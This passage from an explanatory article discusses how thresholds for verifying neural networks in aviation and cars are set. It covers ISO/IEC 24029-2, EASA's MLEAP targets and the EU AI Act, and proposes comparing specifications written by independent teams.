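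The example is hypothetical, so it did not need a finished set of requirements, but working through it improved the design. It revealed that a network might give a wrong answer for an unfamiliar image and that nothing inside the same subsystem could detect this. The revised design therefore uses three networks and has the flight management system compare their outputs. The approach thus helped to identify where a requirement was necessary. The paper leaves operating conditions and error tolerances for customers, engineers and regulators to agree on.

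### What standards and law require

Standards could supply the missing numbers, but the main ones mostly leave them to developers. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (24029-2, 2023) covers formal methods. Developers must define the model's domain, meaning its possible inputs, by clear attributes. To prove that a network copes with noise, they must also state a stability property, which can be a test of whether the variation is under a threshold or a search for the largest stable region. The standard's examples contain numbers, such as rotations of up to 5 degrees and faces at least 40 pixels wide, but these only illustrate the definitions.

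The standard's wording could lead two teams to write different specifications. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. But a note says that a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs" when the input changes are informative, which is the opposite of what the definition implies. The 2022 draft did not contain this contradiction.

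In Europe, EASA's guidance, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, sets objectives for each stage of a model's development. The MLEAP research project looked for ways to meet these objectives. Its results appear in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which contractors wrote and which does not bind the agency. The project tested methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative, and found none sufficient on its own.

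MLEAP did set targets for its three test cases:

- **Transcribing air traffic control:** at most 10 per cent of words wrong. This treats every word alike, although a wrong altitude is much more dangerous than a missing "please".
- **Finding damage on aircraft:** 95 per cent accuracy, with the aim of detecting all or most of the damage. If only 2 per cent of photographs show damage, a system that never reports any is 98 per cent accurate.
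- **Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu:** a model that fits the original table completely.

The third target is close to a complete specification. For the other two, engineers would still have to decide which errors matter.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have also worked on a joint draft process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which mainly covers how developers work and what evidence they produce. A developer who follows it still needs a threshold for the particular model.

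The EU AI Act similarly does not say what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is appropriate, although Article 15 will require an appropriate level once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Providers will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Harmonised standards are meant to add technical detail, and the Act presumes that a provider who follows them meets the requirements they cover. The European committee on AI standards collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2, but its involvement does not make the document a harmonised standard under the Act.

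### Who should set the numbers

There are good reasons to leave numbers out of a general standard. The MLEAP cases alone need three different measures. Even for one pedestrian detector, the acceptable miss rate depends on whether the car has backup radar and how often it drives in fog. If regulators set one number for every detector, it would be too strict for some cars and too lenient for others. Developers might also train their models to meet that number and neglect failures it does not measure.

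But developers who set their own thresholds can wait for the test results and then choose numbers that their models meet. Buyers may not notice, and they cannot easily compare suppliers who used different thresholds. Regulators would also have to assess each choice separately, which takes time and expertise.

A sector can solve part of this problem by setting a limit on acceptable harm. In aviation, for example, guidance for large airliners generally calls for a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Developers can start a risk budget from such a limit. A regulator could also set the conditions that every test must include, such as night and rain, and require developers to publish their calculations.

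This is easier to defend than a single perturbation radius for a whole sector, because a radius that suits one camera may be smaller than another's ordinary noise. But regulators need enough experts to check the calculations. If they don't have enough, a rough fixed number may be better than a calculated one that nobody checks.

### Comparing the work of independent teams

A method is systematic if independent teams given the same requirement write equivalent specifications. Two specifications are strictly equivalent if every model that meets one also meets the other.

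Suppose two teams specify "brake firmly when an obstacle is close and the car is approaching fast". Team A requires y ≥ 0.4 when a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Team B requires y ≥ 0.7 when a ≥ 0.5 and b ≤ 0.2. The original controller, y = ReLU(2a − b), meets both specifications, so the teams see the difference between them only when they try a second model. A controller with y = ReLU(a), which ignores the distance b, meets Team A's specification but not Team B's.

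Researchers could test a method by giving several teams the same requirement, sensor records and limit on harm. The teams would write their specifications separately, some with the method and some without. A verifier would then check 20 models, several with known faults, against each specification. The researchers would count how often the teams' verdicts match, leaving out cases where the verifier reaches no answer.

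They would have to allow for chance. If two teams each accept 18 of the 20 models at random, their verdicts will match about 82 per cent of the time. Teams can also agree for bad reasons, such as all copying a radius of 8/255 from earlier papers. The faulty models help detect this, because a good specification should reject them.

Bennaceur and colleagues did not run such a comparison, and neither did Paul and colleagues. The results would show where a method needs work. If teams choose the same property but different numbers, better measurements or a sector-wide limit might resolve the difference. If they choose different properties, the original requirement is probably ambiguous, and the teams need to ask the people who wrote it what they meant.
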